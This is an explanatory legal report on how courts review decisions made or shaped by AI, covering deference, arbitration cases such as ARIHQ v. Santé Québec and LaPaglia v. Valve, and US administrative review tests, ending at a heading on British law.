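# Standards of Judicial Review for Decisions Made or Shaped by AI

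## What a standard of review is and where AI enters a decision

A standard of review determines how closely a court examines someone else's decision when considering whether to overturn it. When a benefits office stops a payment, an immigration official refuses a visa, or an arbitrator (a private judge chosen by the parties to a dispute) rules that one company owes another money, the loser can often go to court, but the court rarely starts over. Depending on the standard, it may decide the question afresh, ask only whether the decision was reasonable, or intervene only if something went badly wrong with the process. Lawyers use the term "deference" when a court leaves a decision in place although it might have decided differently.

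Officials, employers and arbitrators now give some of this work to AI systems. Judges developed standards of review with human decision-makers in mind, and some of their reasons for deferring to people do not apply to AI.

The choice of standard can settle a case. In *Oxford Health Plans LLC v. Sutter* (2013), a paediatrician accused a health insurer of underpaying him and other doctors. The contract sent disputes to arbitration, and the arbitrator read it as allowing one claim on behalf of all the doctors. The insurer asked the courts to annul that ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused, because it could ask only whether the arbitrator had interpreted the contract, and he had. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas added that they would have had little trouble finding him wrong on de novo review, where a court gives no weight to the earlier answer.

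### Appeal and judicial review

Suppose an English council refuses a disabled man help at home. If the law gives him an appeal on the merits, he can argue that he needs the help and the council was wrong to refuse it, but on judicial review he has to argue that the council acted unlawfully. *Judicial review*, a guide for the public in England and Wales from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, describes the procedure as a challenge to how a public body made its decision, rather than to whether its conclusion was right. If the man wins, the council may still refuse him again, as long as it does so lawfully.

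Legal Action Group, a British legal charity and publisher, lists three issues for judicial review: whether the decision-maker had authority, whether the decision was a permissible one, and whether the procedure was proper. So the court does look at the outcome, but only to see whether it falls within the range the law allows. In Australia, specialist tribunals review the merits of many official decisions, so people can often get a full second look without going to court, as South Australia's Law Handbook explains.

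An appeal does not guarantee a fresh decision. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Definitions* (2022), a guide from the federal appeals court for the western United States, appeal judges accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they have a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake.

A court may uphold a decision it would not have made, partly because many official questions have more than one defensible answer. For example, one careful assessor might give a man six hours of help a week, and another might give him eight. The Supreme Court of Canada's *The Standard of Review* (2019), a plain-language summary by the court's staff, says that courts have to accept any reasonable decision, even if they would have decided differently. If a decision is unreasonable, the court normally sends it back to the original decision-maker, which is called remand.

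Courts sometimes decline to send an unreasonable decision back to the official who made it. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada found that an official had acted unreasonably when she cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Canada to foreign spies. She had not answered several of his main arguments. The judges saw no purpose in a remand because the law allowed only one result, which was that he was a citizen.

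Courts can be lenient about the merits and strict about procedure in the same case. The Ninth Circuit's *Review of Agency Decisions* (2022) tells US judges to uphold an agency's findings of fact unless the evidence would compel a reasonable person to find the opposite. Judges decide de novo whether the agency's procedure met the constitutional requirement of due process, because that is a question of law. Within those constitutional limits, they usually let agencies design their own hearings. An agency may therefore lose even if its AI system reached the right answer, for example because nobody gave the claimant a chance to respond to the system's findings.

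### The scale of standards

The main standards run roughly from the closest examination to the lightest.

| Standard | What the court asks | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| De novo review | What is the right answer? | The meaning of a statute in the US; Canadian courts call their equivalent "correctness" |
| Substantial evidence | Could a reasonable person accept this evidence as enough for the finding? | Facts that a US agency finds in a formal hearing |
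| Reasonableness review | Is the decision rational and justified in light of the law and the facts? | Most decisions by Canadian public bodies; British courts have their own versions |
| Arbitrary-and-capricious review | Did the agency consider the right factors and explain its choice rationally? | US regulations and most other agency policy decisions |
| Review of arbitration awards | Did the arbitrator do the job that the parties assigned? | Private arbitration, where US law allows annulment only on a few narrow grounds |

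The standards in the middle of this scale are less clearly ordered than the table suggests. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes in *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) that substantial evidence and arbitrary-and-capricious review seem to require nearly the same amount of evidence. Reasonableness review in Canada can also be quite searching, as the citizenship case shows.

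A single case may involve several standards, because courts divide it into questions. US judges decide questions of law themselves and defer on facts. For a mixed question, such as whether agreed facts satisfy a legal test, the standard depends on whether answering it is mainly legal or mainly factual work. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the US Supreme Court held that courts must interpret statutes without deferring to agencies, although an agency's reading may still persuade them. An agency that relies on an AI system to interpret a statute can therefore claim little deference, but it can claim much more if the system helps to find facts or make predictions.

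### Why courts defer, and what AI changes

Courts and scholars usually justify deference on five grounds: expertise, authority from a legislature, the parties' consent, a fair process, and economy. Each rests on an assumption about the decision-maker.

Expertise is the most familiar reason for courts to defer to agencies. Officials who handle one kind of case every day learn things that a generalist judge does not know. American courts defer most on scientific and technical matters, including statistics and modelling, and an agency could place an AI model's output in that category. Courts assume that the agency has the knowledge and used it, but the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025) points out that they seldom check. The paper focuses on staff cuts at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which was due to lose almost 23 percent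 of its January 2025 workforce. It proposes that judges ask whether the relevant experts still work at the agency, whether the agency consulted them, and whether it documented the scientific process well enough for others to trace it.

Those questions fit AI well. On the Harvard account, an agency may rely on outside analysis if it independently judges that analysis's reliability. For AI, the question is therefore whether anyone on the staff could judge the system's output, and did. A fluent answer is little evidence of reliability. A contributor to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, asked about American college football on New Year's Day 2026 and found that Google's Gemini reported the winner of the Rose Bowl before the game had begun. The team it named did win, but Gemini also reported a Sugar Bowl winner before that game, and that team lost. Newer or specialised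 systems may be far more accurate, even more accurate than the staff, but a court still needs some evidence of that for the task in hand.

The next ground for deference is authority from a legislature. When Parliament or Congress has given a decision to a particular body, a court that decides afresh takes that decision away from it. The *Chevron* doctrine, which *Loper Bright* ended, combined this ground with expertise. *A Reappraisal of Deference to Expert Regulators* recounts that the doctrine treated an ambiguous statute as an implicit grant of power to a specialist regulator. But a court can rely on one ground without the other. In *Vavilov*, which settled how Canadian courts should choose a standard of review, the majority relied on legislative intent and left expertise out. Two judges objected, calling expertise the core rationale for deference.

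When a legislature gives a power to a body, it assumes that the body will exercise the power itself. AI puts that in doubt even when the system is accurate, because the legislature did not choose the software or its supplier. Another post on Notice & Comment argues that a US agency abdicates its duty to deliberate and explain if it rubber-stamps a course of action that a language model chose. Its example is a proposal from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, to give a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated plan to remove a regulation.

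Courts interfere little with arbitration because the parties consented to it. In the Oxford case, the parties had bargained for the arbitrator's reading of their contract, and the U.S. Supreme Court said that by agreeing to arbitrate they accepted the risk of his mistakes. But the parties must have agreed to this decision-maker. Justice Alito doubted that the ruling could bind doctors who had never accepted the arbitrator's authority to decide a group claim. A party who agreed to a human arbitrator and then learns that an AI system interpreted the contract has a similar complaint if the contract did not cover that use of AI.

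Sometimes a court defers because the person affected has already had a fair process. A trial judge hears witnesses and assesses whether to believe them, so appeal judges, who usually do not hear witnesses, respect the trial judge's findings. Some courts similarly defer to agencies because an agency often decides only after a long procedure in which the public can take part. This deference assumes that someone weighed what people said. If an AI system condensed the evidence or the public comments, a court has reason to ask whether it left out anything important.

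The most practical ground for deference is economy. Full review of every decision would be slow and expensive, and arbitration would become just a first step before a lawsuit. This argument assumes that the first decision-maker was careful enough that repeating the work would be wasteful. AI lets an office issue more decisions than any court could rehear, which strengthens the case for deference. But a faulty system can repeat one error across thousands of files, so closely reviewing a single case might prevent it in many later ones.

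### The roles that AI plays

How far these doubts reach depends on what the AI system did. A solely automated decision is one with no meaningful human involvement. An AI-assisted decision is one that a person takes after a system has done part of the work. The common roles are:

- deciding alone: a system reads a number plate, finds no parking payment and issues a fine;
- scoring or sorting cases: a system ranks benefit claims by risk of fraud, and staff investigate those at the top;
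- recommending an outcome: a system advises a bank employee to refuse a loan;
- summarising the file: a system condenses 300 pages of medical records into two for a disability assessor;
- drafting the reasons: an official decides to refuse a permit, and a system writes the refusal letter.

One system may play several of these roles, and even the less obvious ones can shape the result. The disability assessor makes a real decision, but bases it on two pages that somebody else's software selected. Staff who investigate only the claims at the top of a list never see the ones lower down.

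How an agency uses AI within a given role also matters. Another Notice & Comment contributor argues that an agency writing a regulation is on firmer legal ground if the AI system proposes three standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and the agency picks one than if the system proposes a single standard. The contributor also distinguishes tools whose inputs the agency controls from tools that select their own, which may leave officials unable to tell whether the analysis missed something important.

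Outside suppliers add to the difficulty. SweetREX, a tool for US rulemaking, runs mainly on Google's Gemini. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American research and advocacy group, argues that the government is therefore unlikely to fully understand how the model was trained. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) compares an opaque model to pretext, where an official gives one reason and acts on another. In both cases, the judge may never see the actual reason.

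Drafting seems to be the most harmless role for AI, and it often is. American courts already face a similar problem, because trial judges sometimes adopt findings written by one party's lawyers. The Ninth Circuit reviews such findings under the same deferential standard as others, but with "particularly close scrutiny". A court could treat AI-drafted reasons the same way without a new standard.

### The order of the court's questions

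A court reviewing a decision of this kind has five things to settle, and the earlier answers affect the later ones.

1. Which standard applies? The statute, the contract and the type of question determine this. Where review is de novo, the AI system's part in the earlier answer matters least, since the court gives that answer no weight.
2. What did the AI system do? The final letter may not mention it, so the court may need other documents or testimony.
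3. Did a person decide? An official's signature does not settle the matter if the official approved the output without examining it.
4. Was the procedure fair? The court can reach this question even if the outcome looks right, and in the United States it gives the agency no deference on due process.
5. Do the reasons hold? An American court can uphold an agency only on the grounds that the agency gave when it acted. A better explanation that lawyers, or an AI system, produce afterwards cannot rescue the decision.

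## Arbitration: a model of narrow review

Courts examine arbitrators' decisions, called awards, less closely than almost any others. An award usually binds the parties even if the arbitrator made a serious mistake of law or fact. Anyone who wants lenient review of AI-assisted decisions could cite arbitration as a precedent, so it matters why judges defer to arbitrators and when they stop. In April 2026 a Canadian judge annulled an award because he found that the arbitrator had delegated his job to an AI tool.

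### Why courts leave awards alone

Parties who accept the risk of an arbitrator's mistakes get a private and usually quicker decision in return, often from someone who knows their trade. If a court could correct those mistakes, the parties would lose much of what they bargained for.

The US Supreme Court set out this reasoning in 1960, in three cases brought by the United Steelworkers union. In *United Steelworkers v. Enterprise Wheel & Car Corp.*, an employer had dismissed workers who walked out in protest at a colleague's dismissal. The arbitrator reduced the penalty to a ten-day suspension and ordered back pay, some of it for a period after the union's agreement with the employer had expired. The Court held that judges must enforce a labour award as long as it "draws its essence" from that agreement. It was unclear whether the arbitrator had relied on the agreement or on his own view of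 the law, but the Court did not treat this as a reason to refuse enforcement. It added that arbitrators do not have to give courts their reasons.

The other two cases concerned whether a dispute should go to arbitration at all. In *Warrior & Gulf*, the Court explained that employers and unions choose a labour arbitrator for his knowledge of the workplace and its customs, which even the most able judge would lack. In *American Manufacturing*, the Court told judges to send a grievance to arbitration even if they thought it weak.

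Labour awards come under federal labour law. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 governs most other arbitration in the United States, and section 10 allows a court to annul an award on four grounds:

- someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means;
- an arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial;
- the arbitrators misconducted the case in a way that harmed a party's rights, for example by refusing to hear important evidence;
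- the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they never made a final and definite award.

Ordinary mistakes are not among the grounds for overturning an award under the Federal Arbitration Act, and the parties cannot add them. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and its tenant had agreed that a federal court could overturn the award if the arbitrator got the law wrong. The US Supreme Court refused to enforce that clause and held that the grounds in the Act are exclusive. It left open wider review under state law, which California allows if the parties clearly agree to it. Companies worried about an arbitrator's use of AI therefore cannot agree to have a federal court check the award for legal errors under the Act.

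In the 2013 Oxford case, the Court applied the "exceeded their powers" ground and ruled against the insurer because the arbitrator had "(even arguably)" interpreted the contract. In *Stolt-Nielsen v. AnimalFeeds* (2010), the Court had annulled a ruling because the arbitrators imposed their own view of good policy instead of interpreting the agreement.

Recent challenges show how hard these tests are to meet. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld an award although the arbitrators had failed to ensure that the hearing was recorded. The losing party also complained of constant interruptions, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *Failure to Audio-Record Proceeding Doesn't Invalidate Arbitrators' Award* (2026).

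If an AI tool invents a case and the arbitrator relies on it, he makes a mistake of law, which section 10 does not cover. The Ninth Circuit also annuls awards for "manifest disregard of the law", but it normally requires evidence that the arbitrator knew the law and ignored it, and an arbitrator misled by a false citation believes he is following it. A challenger in the United States would do better to argue that the arbitrator did not do the interpreting himself, since the Oxford test assumes that he did.

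### England and France

English law gives the losing party slightly broader grounds to challenge an award. Section 68 of the Arbitration Act 1996 allows a challenge for a serious irregularity that has caused substantial injustice. Section 69 also allows a limited appeal on a point of law, although parties often exclude it in their contract. American parties cannot add such an appeal by contract under the federal Act.

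Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, considers how section 68 might apply to invented authorities. If the arbitrator introduced them without telling the parties, he may have breached his duty to act fairly, because they had no chance to respond. In *P v. D* (2019), the English High Court set aside an award that rested on a finding that nobody had put to the relevant witness. The challenger must also show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently without the irregularity.

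English law gives a party less protection if the false citation came from the other side. Under section 73, a party loses the right to object to something it could have discovered with reasonable diligence during the arbitration. Looking up a case takes minutes, so a party whose lawyer did not check the opponent's citations may have no remedy later.

Under article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, only a natural person can act as an arbitrator, which excludes companies as well as software. Mayer Brown suggests that a French court could annul an award for breach of the arbitrator's mandate if AI had in effect replaced the arbitrator. However, article 1450 is one of the rules on domestic arbitration, and the code does not list it among the provisions that also apply to international cases, so its force there is less certain.

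### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

The leading ruling on AI in arbitral awards is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's commentary *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes it as apparently the first state court ruling to set aside an AI-drafted award.

Centre de Santé Osman, a private provider of housing and care for adults in Montreal, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the local health authority for a period when it had beds available but its first resident had not yet arrived. A national agreement that Osman's association, ARIHQ, had negotiated with the health minister required providers to give written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but ARIHQ did not send the notice until August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard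 the parties for half a day in July 2025. A month later he dismissed the claim as late, without deciding whether the authority owed the money.

To show that the deadline was valid, Jeanniot cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an arbitration award, none of which existed. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases. He cited other authorities only when summarising the parties' arguments, not in his own analysis.

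#### The argument that failed

Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the award was contrary to public policy. Quebec's Civil Code does not let parties agree on a limitation period different from the statutory one, which is three years for this kind of claim. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the argument because a court hearing an annulment request cannot review the merits. An arbitrator's error of law is not a ground for annulment, even if that law protects public policy. The court may intervene only if the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles.

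The judge also doubted that there had been an error. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a construction contract that allowed a contractor 120 days to give notice of a claim, reasoning that a notice requirement is different from a limitation period. So a real precedent could have supported Jeanniot's conclusion.

#### The argument that succeeded

Quebec law also allows annulment if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure. Santé Québec, which had taken over the health authority, objected that the use of AI does not appear on the statutory list of grounds. Justice Sheehan agreed, but held that this did not settle the matter. He asked what procedure the parties had chosen, and found in it a duty on the arbitrator to write the decision himself. He gave several reasons:

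- **The choice of arbitrator.** The parties picked Jeanniot, although only from a list of ten names, and could expect him to be the one who decided.
- **The work of giving reasons.** A decision-maker often discovers that a first impression was wrong only when trying to justify it in writing. If someone else writes the reasons, this check disappears.
- **The secrecy of deliberations.** Arbitrators must not discuss a pending decision with outsiders, so that the award reflects their opinion alone.
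- **Public confidence.** People will stop using arbitration if they cannot rely on the agreed rules.

Arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks and translators, and the judge saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool, but responsibility for the reasoning has to stay with the arbitrator. He relied partly on guidance from the Canadian Judicial Council, which forbids judges to delegate decisions to a computer program. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (Saint-Arnaud, 2026) reports that Quebec's courts jointly adopted guidelines in September 2026 that reserve judging for judges but allow generative AI for some supporting tasks.

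Santé Québec also argued that the court needed expert evidence before it could find that the arbitrator had used AI. Justice Sheehan applied the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". Because every source behind the reasoning was fictitious, he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

#### Central and peripheral use

A court will not set aside an award for every false citation. Justice Sheehan said a court should weigh the nature of the failing, the damage to the integrity of the process and the effect on the award. An award might stand if the arbitrator used AI only slightly, or on a less important issue. Here the invented sources were central to the reasoning. The judge thought a party could reasonably believe that proper checking would have led Jeanniot to reconsider, and concluded that the breach had probably affected the outcome.

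That conclusion is open to question, because an arbitrator who had done proper research could have found the Court of Appeal's decision on notice clauses and dismissed the claim anyway. But that outcome was not certain, since the court also heard that another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently in another dispute.

The judge added, though he did not need to rule on the point, that a court on appeal or judicial review might uphold a decision despite a procedural breach if the decision contained no error or was reasonable. In an annulment case the court cannot examine whether the award was correct, so it cannot excuse a breach on that basis. Light review of the merits can therefore make a procedural breach harder to excuse.

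Jeanniot gave a different account to *Global Arbitration Review*, a trade publication. He said he wrote the award himself from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities without meaning to change the reasoning, and did not check them. If that is right, the software did not decide the case, and "delegation" is a strong word for what went wrong. Even so, he published reasons he had not verified, and the parties could not tell from the award which parts were his.

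The court annulled the award, awarded costs, and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days instead of sending the case back to Jeanniot. There is no known appeal, and the law firm Gowling WLG mentions none in its commentary. The ruling comes from a court of first instance, so other Canadian courts may take a different view.

Courts abroad may find it useful because many countries have a similar rule. Quebec's rule closely resembles one in the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template that many countries have used for their arbitration statutes, and one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce each other's awards. Germany's similar provision requires that the breach "presumably" affected the award, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

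Invented citations made this case unusually easy to prove. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone would detect excessive reliance on AI without such obvious signs. Detection could be even harder in the United States if the arbitrator gives no reasons, because there would be no citations to check.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

An American court could have ruled on the same question a few months earlier, but the case ended before the court reached it. John LaPaglia, who bought computer games on Valve's Steam platform, accused the company of breaking competition law and causing him to overpay. His arbitration ran together with those of 22 other people. In January 2025 the arbitrator, Michael Saydah, rejected all of LaPaglia's claims.

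LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul the award. He argued that the arbitrator had combined the claims without his consent, had refused to hear relevant evidence, and had "outsourced" his role to AI. The evidence for the last complaint was thin. The petition, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), pointed to statements in the award that nobody had made in evidence, including one about horror elements in Roblox, a children's game. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether a human had written that paragraph, and ChatGPT answered that the paragraph's style suggested AI.

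A chatbot's opinion about the style of one paragraph proves very little, and people also write decisions that include material outside the evidence. In *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, Reynolds mentions two further allegations: that the arbitrator had spoken of using ChatGPT for writing in the past, and that he wanted to finish before a trip. He issued the award 15 days after the last written submission, over the Christmas holidays. Valve replied that the petition itself misquoted a case, and that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer over citations fabricated by AI.

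LaPaglia's legal argument was stronger than his evidence. Valve's contract provided for "a neutral arbitrator" who would give a written, reasoned decision, and LaPaglia said this meant a human. He relied on *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit annulled an award because one arbitrator had falsely claimed to be a lawyer. The comparison is imperfect, since that man sat on the panel and voted, while Saydah was properly appointed. But in both cases the complaint is that someone or something the agreement did not authorize helped make the decision, and a court can consider this without asking whether the award was right.

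In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California never reached this argument. The judge dismissed the petition on 9 December because she had no jurisdiction. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction, so LaPaglia needed either a separate federal issue in the petition or a dispute worth more than $75,000 with someone from another state. The award was for zero dollars, he had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages, and he gave no estimate of the legal fees he hoped to recover. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June 2025.

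The dismissal means state courts will probably hear many of these complaints, because consumer claims are often small and a petition to annul an award rarely raises a federal issue of its own. No US court ruled in LaPaglia's case on whether an arbitrator exceeds his powers by letting AI write the award.

### The AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association and its international division, the ICDR, instead offered an AI arbitrator openly. Mayer Brown describes the service, launched in November 2025, as the first of its kind from a major arbitration institution. Its main safeguards are that the parties must consent, the service handles only a defined type of case, and a human must review the result before it becomes an award.

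The AI arbitrator handles two-party construction disputes that are submitted entirely on documents and involve less than a set amount. These are sensible cases to start with because there are no witnesses to assess. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports the association's estimate that the tool can shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. The association also expects to extend it to more valuable and complex matters, including consumer and employment disputes. Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a Canadian commentary published after the April 2026 ruling, still describes it as limited to construction cases.

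Human sign-off reduces the risk of errors like the one that undid the Quebec award if the reviewer reads the documents and checks the sources. It adds little if reviewers approve nearly everything without much examination. The parties would then have a different complaint from Osman's, because they agreed to AI but did not get the human check they had also agreed to.

Arbitration institutions vary in what they require of human arbitrators who use AI. The association tells its arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, verify AI output against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they use. Daily Jus (2025), an arbitration blog, found that several other major institutions, including the International Chamber of Commerce and the London Court of International Arbitration, had no binding rules.

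### Where consent justifies deference

Arbitration Matters argues that if parties expressly ask an AI system to decide their dispute, a court will have very little room to annul the result. The argument follows from the Quebec ruling, which protected the parties' choice of a human arbitrator. The same principle would protect their choice of an AI. French domestic law limits that choice by requiring a human arbitrator. A party could also still seek annulment for fraud or because it had no chance to present its case.

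The argument depends on both sides having made a real choice. Most decisions that involve AI do not meet that condition:

| Decision | Did the person agree to this way of deciding? | Did the person help to choose who decides? | Is the decision-maker independent of both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction dispute before the AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator | Yes, including the use of AI | Yes, by choosing the service | Yes |
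| Consumer arbitration under standard terms | Only by accepting the terms | Sometimes | It should be |
| Refusal of a public benefit | No | No | No, the agency decides on its own payment |
| Dismissal by a private employer | Only by taking the job | No | No |
| Removal of a post by a social media platform | Only by accepting the terms | No | No |

The benefit claimant's position is the least like arbitration. She did not choose the office, the official or the software, and she cannot take her claim to a competing office. A court may defer to that office for other reasons, but not because she consented. The platform user's position is slightly more like arbitration if he takes the dispute to one of the European Union's independent out-of-court bodies, although their decisions do not bind the platform.

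Consumer arbitration is the hard case. LaPaglia accepted an arbitration clause in Steam's standard Subscriber Agreement, which he could not negotiate. US courts generally enforce such clauses and review the resulting awards as narrowly as awards between large companies. American law therefore treats acceptance of a standard form as consent, at least to arbitration.

Consent to arbitration does not necessarily include consent to an AI arbitrator. A customer who accepted "a neutral arbitrator" several years ago would have expected a person. Companies could change the wording, or rely on clauses that adopt an institution's rules as amended from time to time. Under such a clause, the institution might introduce AI arbitrators by changing its rules, without any new agreement from the customer.

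A dispute about such clauses has reached the US Supreme Court. Aviagames, a mobile games company, lost in the Ninth Circuit and filed a petition in February 2026. According to SCOTUSblog, the company asks whether judges may treat an arbitration agreement as procedurally unfair because it adopts American Arbitration Association rules that are "subject to change". The case is not about AI, but the answer could affect how easily a company brings AI into existing contracts.

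The case for narrow review also depends on when the parties consent. Arbitration Matters recommends that parties address AI in the arbitration clause. Mayer Brown prefers a discussion at the start of each dispute, because the technology changes quickly. The later date is also better for consumers and employees, because by then they know what is at stake and can refuse. A court has a good case for narrow review if a customer chose an AI arbitrator after the dispute arose, with a human arbitrator available on the same terms. The case is much weaker if the only evidence of consent is a clause in terms that few people read.

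Collective agreements raise a similar difficulty, because the union consents on the worker's behalf. The US Supreme Court has accepted that the union's consent binds workers on questions about the agreement, but in *Alexander v. Gardner-Denver* (1974) it let an employee who had lost in arbitration bring his discrimination claim to court.

Even parties whose consent to arbitration was weak are protected against delegation. Osman's association had negotiated the agreement and the choice of arbitrator was limited to ten names, but the court still held that Osman was entitled to a decision by the person appointed. Justice Sheehan also cited the public-law rule that a body with a statutory power must exercise that power itself unless the law allows otherwise.

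Justice Sheehan applied the same idea to rulings of Canada's Federal Court on Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that immigration officers use. Santé Québec had cited those rulings in its defence because the court had dismissed the applicants' complaints about the software. He replied that the evidence in those cases showed an officer, not Chinook, had made the decision. A benefit claimant or visa applicant can therefore ask, as Osman did, whether the authorised person made the decision, even though neither agreed to the narrow review that comes with arbitration.

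## Administrative law: from light to searching review

In February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a McMaster University researcher with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that the refusal letter credited her with an electrician's duties, such as wiring control circuits and building panels for robots. She had never done that work or claimed to have done it. A notice in the letter said that the department had used generative AI in reviewing the application and that an officer had verified the text.

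Unlike the parties to an arbitration, Adé had not agreed to limit what a court could examine. A judge could compare the department's reasons with her file, and courts in the United States, Britain or Canada would probably overturn the refusal for a mistake that plain. The three systems differ more over less obvious mistakes, such as a summary that omits one of an applicant's jobs, or a score from a model that nobody on the staff has checked.

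### The United States: a test for each kind of question

American judges apply different tests to an agency's policy choices, predictions, findings of fact and readings of statutes, and an AI system can contribute to any of these.

#### Policy choices

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The US road safety agency had required carmakers to fit either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. In 1981, under a new president, it withdrew the rule. Carmakers planned to fit automatic belts in almost every car, and the agency reasoned that owners could detach them. The US Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary because, if the belts were a weak option, the agency should have considered requiring airbags, which it had not discussed.

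The Court named four failings that make an agency's decision arbitrary and capricious, and the Ninth Circuit applies the same list. An AI system could lead an agency into each of them:

| Failing | Example involving an AI system |
|---|---|
| The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider | A fraud model counts a claimant's nationality against her, although the law makes it irrelevant |
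| It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem | A summary of public comments omits the main objection, and the agency never answers it |
| Its explanation runs counter to the evidence | The agency calls a model reliable, although its own pilot found frequent errors |
| Its explanation is too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to expertise | An official approves a letter that gives a laboratory scientist an electrician's duties |

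In each example the court would judge the explanation the agency gave at the time, without needing to know how the model works internally. It would ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and drew a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The Ninth Circuit calls this inquiry narrow but "searching and careful".

The point about airbags matters when an AI system proposes the options. An official may pick the best of three proposals, but the agency can still lose if the system left out an obvious fourth. The Court did not expect agencies to examine every conceivable alternative, but airbags were already in the rule that the agency was withdrawing.

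#### Predictions

The best precedent for agencies that rely on models is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, also from 1983. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain nuclear wastes, once in permanent storage, would have no significant effect on the environment. This was uncertain because no such storage site existed. The Supreme Court upheld the rule without dissent, saying that judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise and at the frontiers of science.

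That deference went to the Commission's own judgment. The Commission had disclosed the uncertainty and offset the optimistic assumption with pessimistic ones elsewhere in the same calculation. An agency that adopts a model's forecast without knowing how often the model is wrong has neither disclosed the uncertainty nor offset it.

The Court also contrasted scientific determinations with simple findings of fact. Whether a claimant hid income last year is a simple finding of fact, even if a complicated model produces the answer. An agency would therefore have trouble using *Baltimore Gas* to defend a fraud score about one person, but it might use the case to defend a forecast of total fraud.

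Judges have rejected models even in technical fields. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. overturned the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to classify an industrial chemical as a high-risk pollutant. The agency had used a generic model of how pollutants spread through the air, and the court found no rational relationship between the model and the known behaviour of that chemical. Someone challenging an AI system could make the same argument by showing that its developers had tested it only on a different task or population.

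#### Findings of fact

The substantial evidence test is easier for an agency to meet than its name suggests, because it requires only "more than a mere scintilla" of evidence. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a former construction worker applied for disability benefits. A vocational expert testified that the country had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that a person with his limitations could do. She relied partly on her own private surveys but declined to hand them over because they were confidential client files. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that her refusal did not automatically disqualify the testimony, and that judges must consider each case on its whole record.

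An agency would have a weaker case for treating a commercial model's estimate as substantial evidence when the supplier keeps its data secret than it has for expert testimony based on undisclosed data. An expert has credentials and a history of testimony, and the claimant's lawyer can cross-examine her about her methods. Nobody can cross-examine a model, so the agency would have to provide a witness who understands it. The majority also accepted that secrecy can sometimes prevent testimony from counting as substantial evidence, for example if the expert has no good reason to withhold her data and her testimony shows no other signs of reliability. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, would not have accepted the figures without the underlying data.

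#### Questions of law

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes. It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs most federal agencies, under which courts decide questions of law themselves. The Court left in place the Act's deferential tests for facts and policy. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for instance to set whatever standard is "appropriate". A court then checks that the agency stayed within its discretion and reasoned properly.

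An AI system can blur the line between findings of fact and interpretations of law. Suppose an agency trains a model on twenty years of its own disability decisions. The model's predictions look like findings of fact, but they reproduce whatever the agency's officials took "disabled" to mean. If the officials misread the statute, a court owes their reading no deference, and the agency cannot defend the model by showing that it matches past decisions.

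An agency's reading of a statute is more likely to persuade a judge if the agency considered the question thoroughly and has been consistent. A chatbot's reading would carry little weight if it changed with the wording of the prompt. Agencies receive more deference when they interpret their own regulations. According to the Ninth Circuit, judges may defer if a regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable, official, within the agency's expertise and the product of its "fair and considered judgment". An agency would struggle to meet the last condition if an AI tool drafted the reading and an official approved it in a few minutes.

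### Britain: irrationality and the duty to inquire

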